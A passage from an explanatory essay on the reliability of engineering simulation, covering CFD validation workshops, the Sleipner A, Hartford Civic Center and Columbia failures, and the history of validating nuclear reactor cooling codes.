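A company can choose which of its comparisons to publish. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA) avoids this selection by holding workshops where many groups calculate the airflow around the same shape and submit their results together. One series covers drag, mostly at cruise, and another covers high lift, meaning flight at low speed with the flaps out.

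Participants in the third drag workshop, in 2006, calculated the drag of a wing and fuselage with and without a fairing, a smooth cover where the two meet. Their predictions were blind, because NASA did not test the shapes until October 2007. Tinoco points out that all the codes counted as validated, yet they gave different answers for how much difference the fairing made. The cause was a small bubble of separated flow in the corner between wing and fuselage, which was much larger in some codes' results than in others. It took an expert to see which of the validated codes to believe. Tinoco set aside the results with large bubbles and odd pressures, and presented this selection in June 2006, before there were test data to fit it to. NASA's measurements later confirmed the remaining results.

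Later rounds moved to harder conditions. *Drag Predictions at and beyond Cruise for the Common Research Model* summarises the seventh, held in June 2022, which used an airliner shape that anyone can simulate or test. The results varied enough that the organisers of the eighth set up a working group to find out why, according to AIAA's *DPW-8/AePW-4 Mini Workshop* (2025). AIAA scheduled the eighth round for June 2026, together with a workshop on how wings bend and vibrate in the airflow.

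Results disagree more at high lift. At the fourth high-lift workshop, in 2022, 44 participants submitted 184 sets of results for a half-model of an airliner with its flaps out. All but two of those who took a verification test passed it, but results from averaged-flow codes still varied widely near the stall. These codes also generally failed to predict how lift changed with flap setting, even at low angles of attack. This is a more serious weakness than getting the level of drag wrong, because it also affects comparisons between designs.

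Participants have since put more effort into methods that calculate the large eddies directly and approximate only the small ones, or only those near the aircraft's surface. These methods look more promising near the stall, but at the fifth High Lift Prediction Workshop, in August 2024, the group working on one of them found that codes disagreed about where the flow over a clean wing turns turbulent. Refining the grid might make the answer settle, but the group could not tell whether that answer would be correct.

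NASA (2025) aims to predict maximum lift within 5%, and held a workshop in May 2025 to review its progress. Ball had already reported a Boeing calculation within 2% in 2009, but a close match on one configuration doesn't show that the method will work on another. Tinoco warns that matching data at two or three conditions is inadequate and can mislead, and wants to see a code follow the trends across many conditions and shapes.

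The measurements can mislead too. Boeing's developers once spent nearly a year trying to make a code reproduce the measured position of a shock wave on a wing. In the condition they had chosen, tiny changes in speed or angle moved the shock a long way, so close agreement was never likely. In another case, a mismatch probably arose because the wing in the computer model had the wrong twist. Engineers have to do this kind of work before they can trust a code, but counts of the wings a code saved don't include it.

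### Neural networks in place of solvers

A neural network trained on thousands of completed CFD runs can estimate the flow around a new shape in seconds. This makes it attractive for the huge tables of data that CFD was too slow to produce. Like a wind tunnel, it takes a lot of time and money to set up, because of the training runs, but very little of either for each further result.

A network trained only on averaged-flow solutions is faster, but it will still reproduce their errors near stall, where the flow separates, even for shapes that nobody has simulated or tested in a wind tunnel. Training it on more realistic simulations or on measurements would help, but these are scarcest in the conditions where the older codes fail.

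Claims about the speed of such networks also need care. In 2024, Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim reviewed research on machine learning for fluid equations and found that 60 of the 76 papers claiming to beat a standard solver had used a weak baseline. Suppose a network takes a second and has an error of 2%, while a solver on a fine grid takes an hour and has an error of 0.1%. The network looks 3,600 times faster, but on a coarser grid the solver might reach the same 2% error in a few seconds. A fair test compares the two at the same accuracy and uses the best available solver for the problem.

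### Two surprises in flight

The F/A-18E/F suffered from wing drop. When the fighter manoeuvred near the speed of sound, the flow sometimes separated over one wing before the other, and the aircraft rolled without any command from the pilot. Before the flight tests, engineers had seen only a sudden break in the wind-tunnel curve of lift against angle of attack. Anderson describes a CFD study of whether a code could predict that break. The study confirmed that CFD could help identify the conditions associated with the stall, but by then the engineers already knew what they were looking for. They found the fix, a porous cover over the wing-fold joint, through further flight testing.

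On 2 April 2011 a prototype of the Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in Roswell, New Mexico, during a practice take-off with one engine at idle, killing all four people aboard. Its right wing had stalled just after lift-off. A wing close to the ground produces more lift at a given angle, but it also stalls at a smaller angle than it would higher up. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Gulfstream had overestimated the angle at which the G650 would stall near the ground. The company had used that estimate to set the stall warning, so the warning came too late.

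Gulfstream had also calculated take-off speeds that were too low to achieve with normal technique. When test flights kept exceeding those speeds, the team tried raising the nose more aggressively instead of questioning the calculation. The aircraft had rolled unexpectedly on two earlier flights, and the board concluded that a proper analysis of those events would have exposed the wrong stall angle before the accident. The board blamed the way Gulfstream derived and checked its figures, not a flow solver. A better code might have given a better estimate of the stall angle, but Gulfstream already had flight data that contradicted the estimate it was using.

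### Calculation in place of flight tests

Regulators already accept some calculation in place of tests. For an airliner's performance and handling, American and European rules require tests on an aircraft of the type, or calculations "based on, and equal in accuracy to, the results of testing". A manufacturer can therefore calculate performance at a weight or altitude between those it has flown, but it must do the test flights first.

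The rule on structural loads is slightly less strict. According to Ball (2009), flight measurements must validate the loads unless the manufacturer shows that its methods are reliable. Boeing still relied mainly on the wind tunnel for loads data. For a variant with a longer body or a different wing tip, it used CFD to calculate how the loads differed from those on the aircraft it had already tested. In one case, it used CFD more directly in certification, to calculate how hot the surroundings would get if flame burned through the casing of an engine's combustor.

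Replacing flight tests is a much larger step. The experts Malik and Bushnell consulted expected aircraft makers to keep the wind tunnel as an independent check long after CFD became their main source of data. Dropping that check would require confidence in the code over the whole range of flight, and programme managers have good reason to avoid a risk they can't estimate. Ball (2008) described "certification by demonstration" as current practice and "certification by simulation" as the future, and asked when that future would arrive. Fifteen years later, Mani and Dorgan still described certification by analysis as a future standard practice.

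## The case that risk moved into the models, from structural failures

The best-known evidence that simulation moved risk into the models comes from structures such as arena roofs and offshore platforms. Unlike a car or an airliner, such a structure is usually one of a kind and first carries its full load when it goes into use, so an error in the calculation can go unnoticed until the structure fails.

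The argument has three premises. First, calculation lets engineers trim material that their predecessors would have left in as a precaution, and attempt shapes that nobody could analyse by hand. Second, engineers come to trust the calculations faster than they improve their ways of checking them. Third, the remaining errors are where the calculation shows no problem, so nobody looks there. If all three are true, structures can become lighter and more ambitious without becoming safer.

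### Petroski's version

The American engineer Henry Petroski made this argument in his 1985 book *To Engineer Is Human*. STRUCTURE magazine (2014) reports that a run of embarrassing failures in the late 1970s and early 1980s prompted the book, including the collapse of an arena roof in Hartford, Connecticut. Martin and Delatte (2001) reprint the central passage in *Another Look at Hartford Civic Center Coliseum Collapse*. Petroski argues that when engineers calculated by hand, optimising every part was impractical, so they settled for structures that were somewhat extravagant and probably extra safe. A computer makes it practical to give every part the least weight the rules allow, which leaves little room for mistakes in calculation, manufacture or construction.

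Suppose the rules require a wall to withstand 1.5 times the calculated load, and the true load turns out to be 1.9 times the calculated one. A wall that a cautious designer had built to withstand twice the calculated load would survive, but one trimmed to exactly 1.5 times would fail, although both designers made the same mistake about the load.

Petroski also worried about novelty. Bookin' with Sunny's review of *To Engineer is Human* quotes his warning that the further engineers move away from experience, "the less likely we are to think of all the right questions".

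### The sinking of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for Statoil, the Norwegian state oil company. Its concrete base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 hollow cells, four of which extended upwards as shafts to support the deck. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck. The operation would take the base about 20 metres deeper than it would stand in service. When it was about 5 metres short of the planned depth, a wall gave way and the sea poured into one of the shafts. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), almost 1,000 tonnes of water entered every minute. The base sank in about 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt.

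The wall was one side of a tricell, a small triangular space enclosed by the straight walls between neighbouring cells. The tricells were open at the top and filled with seawater, while the shaft on the other side of the wall contained air. The water pushed on the wall along its whole length, but only the corners held it. The most dangerous force was therefore the shear at the ends, which tends to make the wall slide past its supports.

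An engineer can work out this force in a minute. The pressure p acts on a wall of length L, and by symmetry each end carries half the total, so for every metre of height

shear at each end = p × L ÷ 2.

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) includes an exercise for engineers on a simplified tricell with a wall 5 metres long. The wall failed under about 65 metres of water, which presses on each square metre with about 65 tonnes. A strip of wall 1 metre high carries 325 tonnes, so each end supports about 163 tonnes. The load on each end doesn't depend on how thick or stiff the wall is.

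The designers' computer analysis gave much lower shear forces. Oil & Gas Journal's *STATOIL CITES DESIGN ERRORS IN SLEIPNER STRUCTURE LOSS* (1991) reports that the model divided the structure into 23,000 finite elements, and that the calculated shear forces where the structure failed were only 53% of the correct values. In the example, that would be 86 tonnes instead of 163. The true force was 1.9 times the calculated one, as in the example of the two walls. The 53% figure means an underestimate of 47%, while other accounts give 43% or 45%.

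### How the mesh hid half the force

The designers modelled the complete structure at once, and their computers could handle only a coarse mesh. Each tricell wall had four elements along its length. The shear in such a wall is zero in the middle and rises linearly towards each end, but each of these simple elements gives only one shear value, at its centre.

An analyst can work around this. With a pressure of 1 unit, the correct shear at the end of the 5-metre wall is 2.5. In NAFEMS's basic mesh, a single rectangular element stretches from the middle of the wall to the end, and the value at its centre is 1.25, which is exact for that point. Extending a straight line from zero at the middle of the wall through 1.25 gives 2.5 at the end.

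The designers had skewed the elements in the Sleipner tricells to fit the corners, so the elements were not rectangles. NAFEMS repeated the calculation with similarly distorted elements and found that the value at the centre was about 48% too low. A straight line through that value gives an answer at the end of the wall that is too low by the same percentage.

NAFEMS also shows that an analyst can get the correct shear from any mesh, however coarse, by using the forces at the nodes instead of the stresses inside the elements. The program calculates both, and the forces at the nodes always balance the applied load. The Sleipner model therefore probably contained the correct shear, and the error came from how the designers extracted it from the stresses.

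### More than one error

The wrong shear force would not have sunk the platform if the wall had been stronger. *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (Ivar, 1997), a paper from SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigators, attributes the loss to two simultaneous errors, the inaccurate finite element analysis and the designers' arrangement of the reinforcing steel. Statoil counted three decisive errors because it separately listed the failure to produce a dedicated design for the joint between the walls. It concluded that correct forces alone would not have produced a correct design.

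*FAILURE OF AN OFFSHORE PLATFORM* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains what was wrong with the steel. A straight bar with a plate at each end ran across each corner of the tricell, but it was only about a metre long and stopped too soon inside the walls. The stirrups, bars that tie the two faces of a wall together and resist shear, ended just below the place where the wall failed. The wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the stirrups had continued upwards or the bars across the corner had been half a metre longer.

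The designers had also used a formula from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977 that greatly overestimated the wall's strength. It predicted failure at a water depth of 120 metres, almost twice the real figure. The design requirement was 105 metres (70 metres with a safety factor of 1.5), so the wall would apparently have passed even if the engineers had used the correct shear force. The formula drew on American rules from 1971, and *The Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Selby, Vecchio and Collins, 1997) found that the American rules still in force were "very unconservative". The formula's error weakens Sleipner as a case against simulation, because an engineer working entirely by hand could have used the same formula.

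Two kinds of evidence support this account. Norwegian Contractors, the company that designed and built the base, had eight sections of the structure tested at full scale, and the tests confirmed its engineers' conclusions. Collins and Vecchio, at the University of Toronto, analysed the wall with a finite element program based on their laboratory's experiments on reinforced concrete. Their first run predicted failure at 62 metres, compared with the estimated 65. They already knew the depth at which the platform had sunk, so the prediction was not blind, but it shows that a finite element program could analyse this wall accurately when its model of concrete was based on good tests.

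### Why the checks missed it

*Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reconstructs the design from company reports and interviews with the engineers. The history fits Petroski's argument closely. Norwegian rules allowed smaller safety margins under certain conditions, partly because the industry trusted finite element results. The designers took pride in slimming the structure, and specified outer walls 490 millimetres thick instead of 500. They had good reason to save weight, since a base won't float if its walls are too thick. But the engineers also rejected a proposal to put a minimum amount of steel at every level of the tricells regardless of the computer results. The steel would have added cost and weight, and they were confident that the calculations had shown where it was needed.

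Thinning the tricell walls also made the calculation less accurate. The walls were too long for their new thickness, so the designers filled in the corners with concrete to shorten them. This cut the number of elements along each wall in the model from six to four, which the team thought would not affect accuracy.

The design also departed from earlier practice. Cracks had appeared in the tricell corners of the Statfjord A platform in the 1970s, and later designs used curved bars across the corners to stop them. On Sleipner the engineers replaced these with the straight bars. On other platforms the tricells were closed and the crew could control the water pressure in them, whereas Sleipner's were open to the sea.

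In October 1988 a consulting firm questioned the skewed elements in the mesh, and the firm checking the design was concerned about irregular ones. The team checked them all, corrected some, and left those in the tricells unchanged. According to its handbook, elements generally gave good results up to a skew of 45 degrees, and these were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees. Similar elements had also passed review on an earlier platform.

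The software tested several thousand locations against several hundred combinations of loads, and identified the critical ones for engineers to check by hand. It did not identify the ends of the tricell walls as critical, because it had underestimated the force there and overestimated the strength. This is the clearest support for the third premise, because the engineers did check the computer's results, but only those the program had selected.

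Wackers goes too far in concluding that there was "no error" at the time because every decision met the standards of the people making it and investigators saw the errors only afterwards. The depth of water and the length of the wall were both known in 1988, and engineers could have multiplied them without hindsight. But Wackers explains persuasively why competent engineers didn't, and why more procedure might not have helped. Collins and colleagues also note that expensive and very formal quality assurance failed to detect the errors.

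The same mistake was in the base of another platform, Draugen, which Norwegian Contractors was building for Shell. Shell stopped work for about three months while it obtained independent analyses. Unlike a bad weld, which normally affects one structure, a bad method of calculation can affect every structure that a firm designs with it.

### A replacement designed by hand

Statoil needed a new base quickly, because it had contracts to deliver gas from October 1993 and the lost production was worth perhaps $1 million a day. Finding and fixing the flaws in the software would have taken too long. According to Collins and colleagues, the engineers went back to the slide-rule methods used for the first such platforms twenty years earlier. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure by hand and builders had finished most of it.

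The new base kept the general layout but had thicker walls and much more steel. The engineers used hand calculations to check the computer analysis and ran full-scale tests before each new stage of loading. Wackers doubts that anyone would have approved such tests before the accident. The new base received its deck in April 1993, and gas production began that August.

The original had taken about three years to design and build, so giving up the computer did not slow the work on this structure. The comparison unfairly favors hand calculation, though, because the engineers already had a layout to copy, and Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS* describes 700 to 800 people working on the replacement day and night.

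Sources differ on what the accident cost. Collins and colleagues value the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million. Lindberg puts the wreck at 1.8 billion Norwegian kroner and the insurance payments at 2.3 billion, very roughly $280 million and $350 million at the time. The $700 million figure probably includes the delay to the gas field.

### The Hartford roof

At Sleipner nobody had a measurement that contradicted the computer until the wall broke, but engineers at the Hartford Civic Center had several before the roof collapsed. The roof measured 300 by 360 feet and rested on only four supports. It was a space frame, a three-dimensional lattice of steel bars, and its designers chose an unusual and cheaper version. Hoke (2020), a lawyer for the American Society of Civil Engineers, writes that the engineers relied on the most advanced software of the day because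 the roof was complex and included so many cost-saving measures.

The contractors assembled the frame on the ground, where inspectors found that some joints had already moved more than expected. After jacks had lifted it into place, it sagged twice as much as the computer had predicted. The design engineers replied that such differences were to be expected because the calculation had used simplifying assumptions. Later a subcontractor found that the panels for the edge of the roof wouldn't fit because the frame was so distorted, and the project manager told the subcontractor to deal with it. A member of the public also reported the sag, and the engineers again said the roof was safe.

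The roof of the Hartford Civic Center collapsed under snow at 4:19 on the morning of 18 January 1978, hours after about 5,000 people had watched a basketball game there. Nobody was hurt. The load that night was 66 to 73 pounds per square foot, and the roof should have been able to carry at least 140.

Martin and Delatte describe the findings of Lev Zetlin Associates, the firm that investigated for the city. The main problem was buckling, in which a bar under compression bows sideways and gives way. For a slender bar this happens at a load of

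P = π² E I ÷ L²,

where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the bar's cross-section, and L is the length between braces. The designers had assumed braces every 15 feet along the top bars. The outer ones actually had none for 30 feet, and doubling L cuts the buckling load to a quarter. The designers had also chosen a cross-shaped section with a low value of I. Some of the bars along the edges were overloaded by 852%.

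The computer model contained only the main bars and applied the roof's weight only at the main joints. The investigators thought a model that included the secondary bars and loads at the points between the main joints would have revealed the instability. The designers had also underestimated the frame's weight by about 20%.

Hoke writes that people often cite Hartford as the archetypal case of relying too much on computers. The design engineers disputed the findings, however, and other investigators blamed twisting of the bars or a faulty weld. The project also had failings unrelated to software. The construction manager refused to hire a structural engineer to inspect the work, and the city waived its usual independent review of the design. But the engineers had an early test in which their model was off by a factor of two. They were right that a simplified model won't match reality exactly,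 but they didn't establish that the simplifications could account for a difference that large.

### Crater and the space shuttle Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers at Boeing estimated the damage with a formula called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) gives it as

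p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ₁^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) ÷ (S^(1/4) × ρ₂^(1/6)).

Here p is how deep the debris penetrates a heat-protection tile. L, d and ρ₁ are the debris's length, diameter and density, and V is its speed perpendicular to the tile. V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and S and ρ₂ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers developed the original equation in 1966 for tiny meteoroids and later adapted it to the shuttle with tests on small projectiles. The equation is a curve fitted to experiments rather than a simulation, but engineers can misuse a simulation in the same way.

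| | Validated range | Columbia estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (feet per second) | up to 810 | about 700 |
| Density (pounds per cubic foot) | 1 to 3 | 2.4 |
| Length ÷ diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Diameter (inches) | 0.4 to 2 | 6 |

Three of the four inputs were within the tested range, but the engineers estimated the foam's volume at 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the 3 cubic inches of the largest test projectile. For debris of a given shape, the formula makes depth proportional to diameter, so it predicts that a 6-inch piece goes three times as deep as a 2-inch one, but nobody had tested whether that was true.

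Crater predicted that the foam would penetrate deeper than the tile's thickness. The engineers discounted this, partly because Crater had overestimated the damage in earlier tests, and partly because it did not account for the stronger layer at the bottom of the tile. The first reason relied on extrapolation, since the earlier tests had used only small projectiles.

The foam had actually hit the front edge of the wing, which was made of a different material, reinforced carbon. For this material the team used a similar formula, based on tests with ice, which predicted that debris would break through at angles above 15 degrees. One of the team's scenarios had debris hitting there at 21 degrees, but the engineers reasoned that foam would not penetrate because it is less dense than ice. Hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned on 1 February, and the shuttle broke up, killing all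 seven astronauts. In tests after the accident, foam made a 16-by-17-inch hole.

Hartford's engineers believed a reassuring calculation over an alarming measurement, whereas Columbia's engineers set aside an alarming calculation because of their own judgment. The board also found that managers began the mission believing foam strikes were not a safety issue, and that a trusted expert confirmed this early on without analysis (Spaceflight Now, *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*). People who already expected the shuttle to be safe had a result so uncertain that they could interpret it as they liked. This is a better explanation of the accident than too much faith in computers, which accounts for little of it.

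### Five ways a model can fail

The three accidents include five different kinds of failure, and each needs a different check.

| Kind of failure | Example | What could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution | Sleipner's skewed elements gave about half the true shear | A hand calculation |
| Wrong equations | Hartford's model left out the secondary bars; the concrete code overestimated the strength of Sleipner's wall | Measuring the frame; testing a wall section |
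| Wrong load case | Hartford's model put loads only at the main joints and underestimated the frame's weight | An independent review of the inputs |
| Use outside the validated range | Crater's users applied it to debris 400 times too large | Comparing each input with the test data |
| Wrong reading of results | Engineers explained away Hartford's sag and Crater's predicted depth | A second opinion from outside the team |

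Faster computers help mainly with the first kind of failure. The Sleipner designers used a coarse mesh because a finer one took too much computing, and an engineer today could use the finer one. More computing power wouldn't have added the missing bars to the Hartford model or given Crater's users data on how tiles respond to large pieces of foam. It may make the last kind of failure more common, if engineers get many more results and have no more time to think about each one.

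### How common such failures are

Three famous accidents can't show that simulation made structures more dangerous, because case studies are written about the structures that fail. Engineers have designed an enormous number of buildings, bridges and platforms with finite element analysis, and very few have collapsed because of an error in it. Norwegian Contractors had built eleven platforms of the same general type before Sleipner A, most or all with the help of such analysis, and had lost none.

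Neither Petroski's case nor the accident investigations show what share of structural failures involve computer errors. Martin and Delatte mention a 1983 survey in which local leaders of the American Society of Civil Engineers thought engineering failures were all too common, but that is an opinion about failures in general. A reliable figure for the share involving computer errors would help, but it would not show whether the total rate of failure rose or fell when engineers began to use computers, which is the question here.

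Engineers also ignored warnings long before they had computers. Hoke compares Hartford with the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907. Petroski's later work discusses the observation that major bridge failures come about thirty years apart, perhaps because each generation fails to pass on what it learned. If that explanation is right, computers added a new form of overconfidence to a problem engineers already had.

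But counting collapses underestimates how many models are wrong. Shell learned of the error in Draugen only because Sleipner sank. Other structures may contain similar errors and still stand because their safety margins are large enough to cover them. This supports a narrower version of Petroski's argument, that trimming margins is dangerous when engineers don't know how large the errors in their models are.

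### Benchmarks and standards

In the early 1970s John Robinson, who later co-founded NAFEMS, warned that errors in programs and models were commonplace and that "computer-aided catastrophe" was only a matter of time. NAFEMS, which dates from 1983, became known for its benchmarks, which are small, precisely defined problems, many with exact solutions. An engineer runs one on a program and compares the program's answer with the benchmark's. This tests the software and shows how fine a mesh a certain kind of element needs.

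The Sleipner team could have seen the danger from a benchmark resembling the tricell. When NAFEMS analysed a simplified version of the wall, one common way of extracting the bending force from the stresses needed 32 elements along each edge to get within 5% of the correct value. But the engineers would have had to choose the right benchmark and see that it applied. A benchmark is also only a form of verification, so it would not have exposed the formula that overestimated the concrete's strength.

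After Sleipner, Ivar recommended more teaching of basic mechanics, more robust ways of calculating forces from stresses, and automatic warnings in commercial software. Shell's manager for the Draugen base began having independent experts test all the important conclusions. Connecticut became one of the few American states to require independent review of certain buildings. ASME published its guide more than thirty years after Robinson's warning and fifteen years after the sinking. Checking calculations is also a safety practice, and it took about as long to mature as many of the physical remedies that engineers designed with those calculations.

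## The case that experiments set the pace, from reactor cooling codes

The third view is that engineers can trust a code only as fast as someone can build and run the experiments that test it. Reactors are the clearest case. Volkswagen could crash the car it had simulated, and Boeing could put its wing in a wind tunnel, but nobody could stage the worst cooling accident at a working power station. Fell and Modro (1990), in *An Account of the OECD LOFT Project*, note that such a test could badly damage the plant, and that no programme of full-scale tests could cover every design and every accident. Engineers therefore had to test the codes on smaller equipment, which in the United States took from the mid-1960s to the late 1980s.

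### What the code has to predict

In most power reactors, water under high pressure carries heat from the core to the steam generators and back. Leeper described what should happen if the pipe that returns the water to the reactor breaks clean through:

1. The pressure drops until the water, at about 300°C, starts to boil. Steam and water rush out of the break. Engineers call this stage blowdown.
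2. The chain reaction stops by itself, because it needs water between the fuel rods. Radioactive decay still produces about 5% of full power at first, which is 150 megawatts in a core of 3,000.
3. Steam surrounds the rods and cools them much less well than water did. The cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, heats up quickly.
4. Tanks of pressurised water start to empty into the unbroken pipes. This emergency water has to fall to the bottom of the vessel through the downcomer, a ring-shaped gap just inside the vessel wall, while steam may be rising the other way.
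5. When the bottom of the vessel is full, the water climbs into the core, sputtering against the hot metal, and cools the rods.

A reactor system code has to model all of this correctly, because each step sets the starting conditions for the next. If the cladding gets too hot, it reacts with steam and turns brittle. Swollen cladding can also block the channels that carry emergency cooling water.

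Steam and water are hard to calculate together because they move at different speeds. Suppose steam makes up a fraction x of the mass flowing through a pipe and moves S times as fast as the water. The fraction of the pipe's volume that it fills is

1 ÷ (1 + S × (1 − x)/x × ρ(steam)/ρ(water)),

where ρ is density. At atmospheric pressure, water is about 1,600 times as dense as steam. If x is 1% and both move at the same speed, steam fills 94% of the pipe and water only 6%. If the steam moves ten times as fast, water fills 38%. The code's estimate of how much water is left to cool the fuel therefore changes more than sixfold with the value of S.

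No basic law gives that value, which depends on whether the steam travels as bubbles in water or as a gas carrying droplets. The pattern keeps changing during blowdown. Engineers measure friction and heat transfer for each pattern in a laboratory, fit formulas to the measurements, and put the formulas into the code. They can use a faster computer to divide the reactor into more volumes, but that doesn't correct a formula that nobody has tested in the right conditions.

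### Emergency water that missed the core

In the late 1960s reactor makers saw little need for more tests. At a meeting in February 1968 they said they had enough information for their current designs, according to Samuel Walker's NRC history, *Containing the Atom*. They regarded research mainly as a way to confirm that their designs were cautious. The regulator's outside advisers disagreed, because nobody had fully tested the safety systems under the conditions of a major accident.

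Small-scale tests at Semiscale changed the argument. Semiscale was a vessel and pipes at the government's test station in Idaho, with electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. Idaho National Laboratory's *1968 Semiscale Blowdown Tests* explains that engineers built it to validate computer models of the accident. In November and December 1970, researchers ran four tests in which they let the hot water escape and then injected emergency water. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

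*Semiscale Blowdown and Emergency Core Cooling (ECC) Project Test Report* (Olson, 1972) described three further tests to investigate the cause. In one, the researchers injected no emergency water, for comparison, and the heater rods behaved much the same as in the other two. For the first 8 to 10 seconds of injection, steam flowing backwards through the core swept most of the water out through the break. As the steam slowed, water collected at the bottom of the vessel until it blocked the steam's way out. Pressure then built up and was released in bursts, and this process apparently threw out nearly all the water eventually.

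Semiscale was a poor copy of a reactor. Its core was 9 inches long instead of 144, and it had one cooling loop where a power station has two to four, so the water had fewer ways to reach the core. Olson warned that any direct extrapolation to a reactor would be invalid. The tests showed that the existing methods of calculation had not predicted what happened in a much simpler machine, but they didn't show that emergency cooling would fail in a power station. One of the scientists felt fairly sure that a real core could be flooded, but said "our difficulty is that we can't quantify the margin of safety we have".

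Other tests also contradicted industry assumptions. Manufacturers maintained that cladding would survive below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that it turned significantly brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or after 35 minutes at 1,950°F. They also found that rods could swell by more than 100%, while industry experiments had suggested a maximum of 60%.

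### Hearings and a pessimistic rule

The Atomic Energy Commission set up a task force to examine the codes and tried to keep the test results secret until the task force reported. The Washington Post published the results in May 1971. Most of the task force thought the calculations were generally conservative, but some members called the codes unproven and unreliable on important points.

In June 1971 the commission issued interim rules without waiting for them to agree or for new experiments. The rules limited the calculated cladding temperature to 2,300°F. Manufacturers also had to assume that all the emergency water injected during blowdown, between a quarter and a third of the total, was lost. To comply, a few plants would have to cut power, by 2% at some and by an estimated 7 or 8% at two reactors in Florida.

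The interim rules satisfied few critics, and the commission opened public hearings in early 1972. *ECCS Integrity Questioned*, an unofficial history, says the hearings took up 135 days over a year and a half. The Atomic Energy Commission's *Concluding Statement of Position of the Regulatory Staff* (1973) mentions more than 22,000 pages of transcript, including the views of two staff members who largely disagreed with the staff's original position. The staff now proposed a limit of 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), based on the experiments with brittle cladding, and wanted manufacturers to calculate the effects of swelling explicitly.

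The commission issued the final rule in January 1974. It limited the temperature and oxidation of the cladding, and its Appendix K prescribed how to calculate them. Where knowledge was poor, Appendix K required pessimistic assumptions. Manufacturers had to assume that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power, a requirement the NRC relaxed in 2000. Later research showed that the prescribed formula for decay heat was also more than 20% too high for the first part of the accident. Together, these two assumptions meant that at least 22% more heat had to be removed from the calculated core than from a real one at its licensed power.

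This was a reasonable way to use codes that nobody fully trusted, because a large enough margin can cover an error of unknown size. But the people choosing the assumptions still have to know which direction is pessimistic. Researchers later found that one of the models in Appendix K erred on the unsafe side.

### Sixteen years to a nuclear test

The main experiment was the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), a small reactor in Idaho that engineers built so they could cut off its cooling. When they began planning it in 1962, they intended to let the core melt and see what happened. In 1967 the commission changed the aim to testing emergency cooling, which required redesigning the reactor and nearly stopped construction for two years.

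| Date of estimate | First tests with a nuclear core |
|---|---|
| 1967 | May 1971 |
| Early 1970 | Late 1974 |
| Actual date | December 1978 |

Walker also blames weak management by the contractor, strict quality standards and tight budgets. Idaho National Laboratory adds that the contractors could not get the main pump and heat exchangers delivered on schedule. The commission meanwhile preferred to spend on breeder reactors, a newer type that would make more fuel than it used. Its annual budget for safety research on ordinary reactors fell from more than $30 million in the mid-1960s to about $23 million between 1968 and 1971.

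LOFT produced 50 megawatts of heat, a sixtieth as much as a large power reactor, and its fuel rods were half the normal length. One working loop stood in for three, and a second loop contained valves that opened to imitate a broken pipe. In the first two nuclear tests, in December 1978 and May 1979, the cladding stayed cooler than expected because water rewetted it much earlier than the engineers had predicted. Minners (1985), in *Proposed Revision to the ECCS Rule and Draft Regulatory Guide*, reviewed an NRC staff paper reporting that temperatures in LOFT were more than 600°F (about 330°C) below those calculated by the Appendix K method.

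That difference is not the safety margin of a power station. Fell and Modro attribute the early wetting partly to LOFT's short core, and they report doubts about how to interpret readings from the thermometers on the outside of the rods. In July 1982 experts from ten countries concluded that early wetting had dominated every large-break test but one, to a degree unlikely in a full-size plant. Researchers ran further tests to address this, including one in which the pumps slowed quickly. By July 1985 they had completed 44 experiments, only six of which tested large breaks with nuclear fuel.

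### Bridging the difference in size

Engineers dealt with scale by dividing the problem. Fell and Modro explain that engineers tested single parts, such as a pump or a bundle of rods, at close to full size. They used those results to build the formulas in the code, then used the whole code to predict experiments on complete but smaller systems such as LOFT. The two sets of data had to stay separate, for the same reason that a calibrated model needs new measurements to test it. Predictions for a facility that had not yet run were especially valuable, because nobody making them could have seen the results.

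Even so, answering the question that Semiscale had raised required larger test facilities. Germany, Japan and the United States divided the work in a joint programme called 2D/3D. Japan built large models of a core, the United States supplied instruments and checked one of its codes against the results, and Germany built a facility with a full-size downcomer. At full size, water could flow down the side away from the break while steam escaped on the other. The gap in a small model is too narrow for the two to separate in this way, so small tests exaggerated how much water was lost. Damerell and Simons (1993) compiled the programme's answers in *Reactor Safety Issues Resolved by the 2D/3D Program* more than 22 years after the first surprising Semiscale result.

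### One code, different answers

From 1973, an international committee on nuclear safety organised "standard problems", in which teams from several countries used their codes to predict the same experiment. Even teams that used the same code could get noticeably different results, which engineers came to call the user effect.

Thompson and Kmetyk (*RELAP5 Assessment*, Sandia National Laboratories, 1983) simulated a LOFT test in which the reactor cooled rapidly after its turbine tripped. They had to divide the equipment into 181 volumes with 193 connections, estimate the resistance of each bend, and choose among several ways of treating steam and water. They first ran what they called a "blind" calculation, then revised it using the measurements.

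The code eventually matched the test in detail, but only after Thompson and Kmetyk carefully selected the modelling options, adjusted the boundary conditions within measurement error, and changed the description of the pumps. With other choices, the results could be far from the data later in the test. Thompson and Kmetyk also found faults in the code, including large errors in the total mass and energy.

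Another team could have made different choices that looked just as sensible beforehand. The Sandia analysts could use measurements to identify the wrong choices, but someone calculating an accident at a power station has none. Validating a reactor code therefore also means validating how analysts use it, including their rules for dividing up the plant and selecting options.

### Large breaks and a small one

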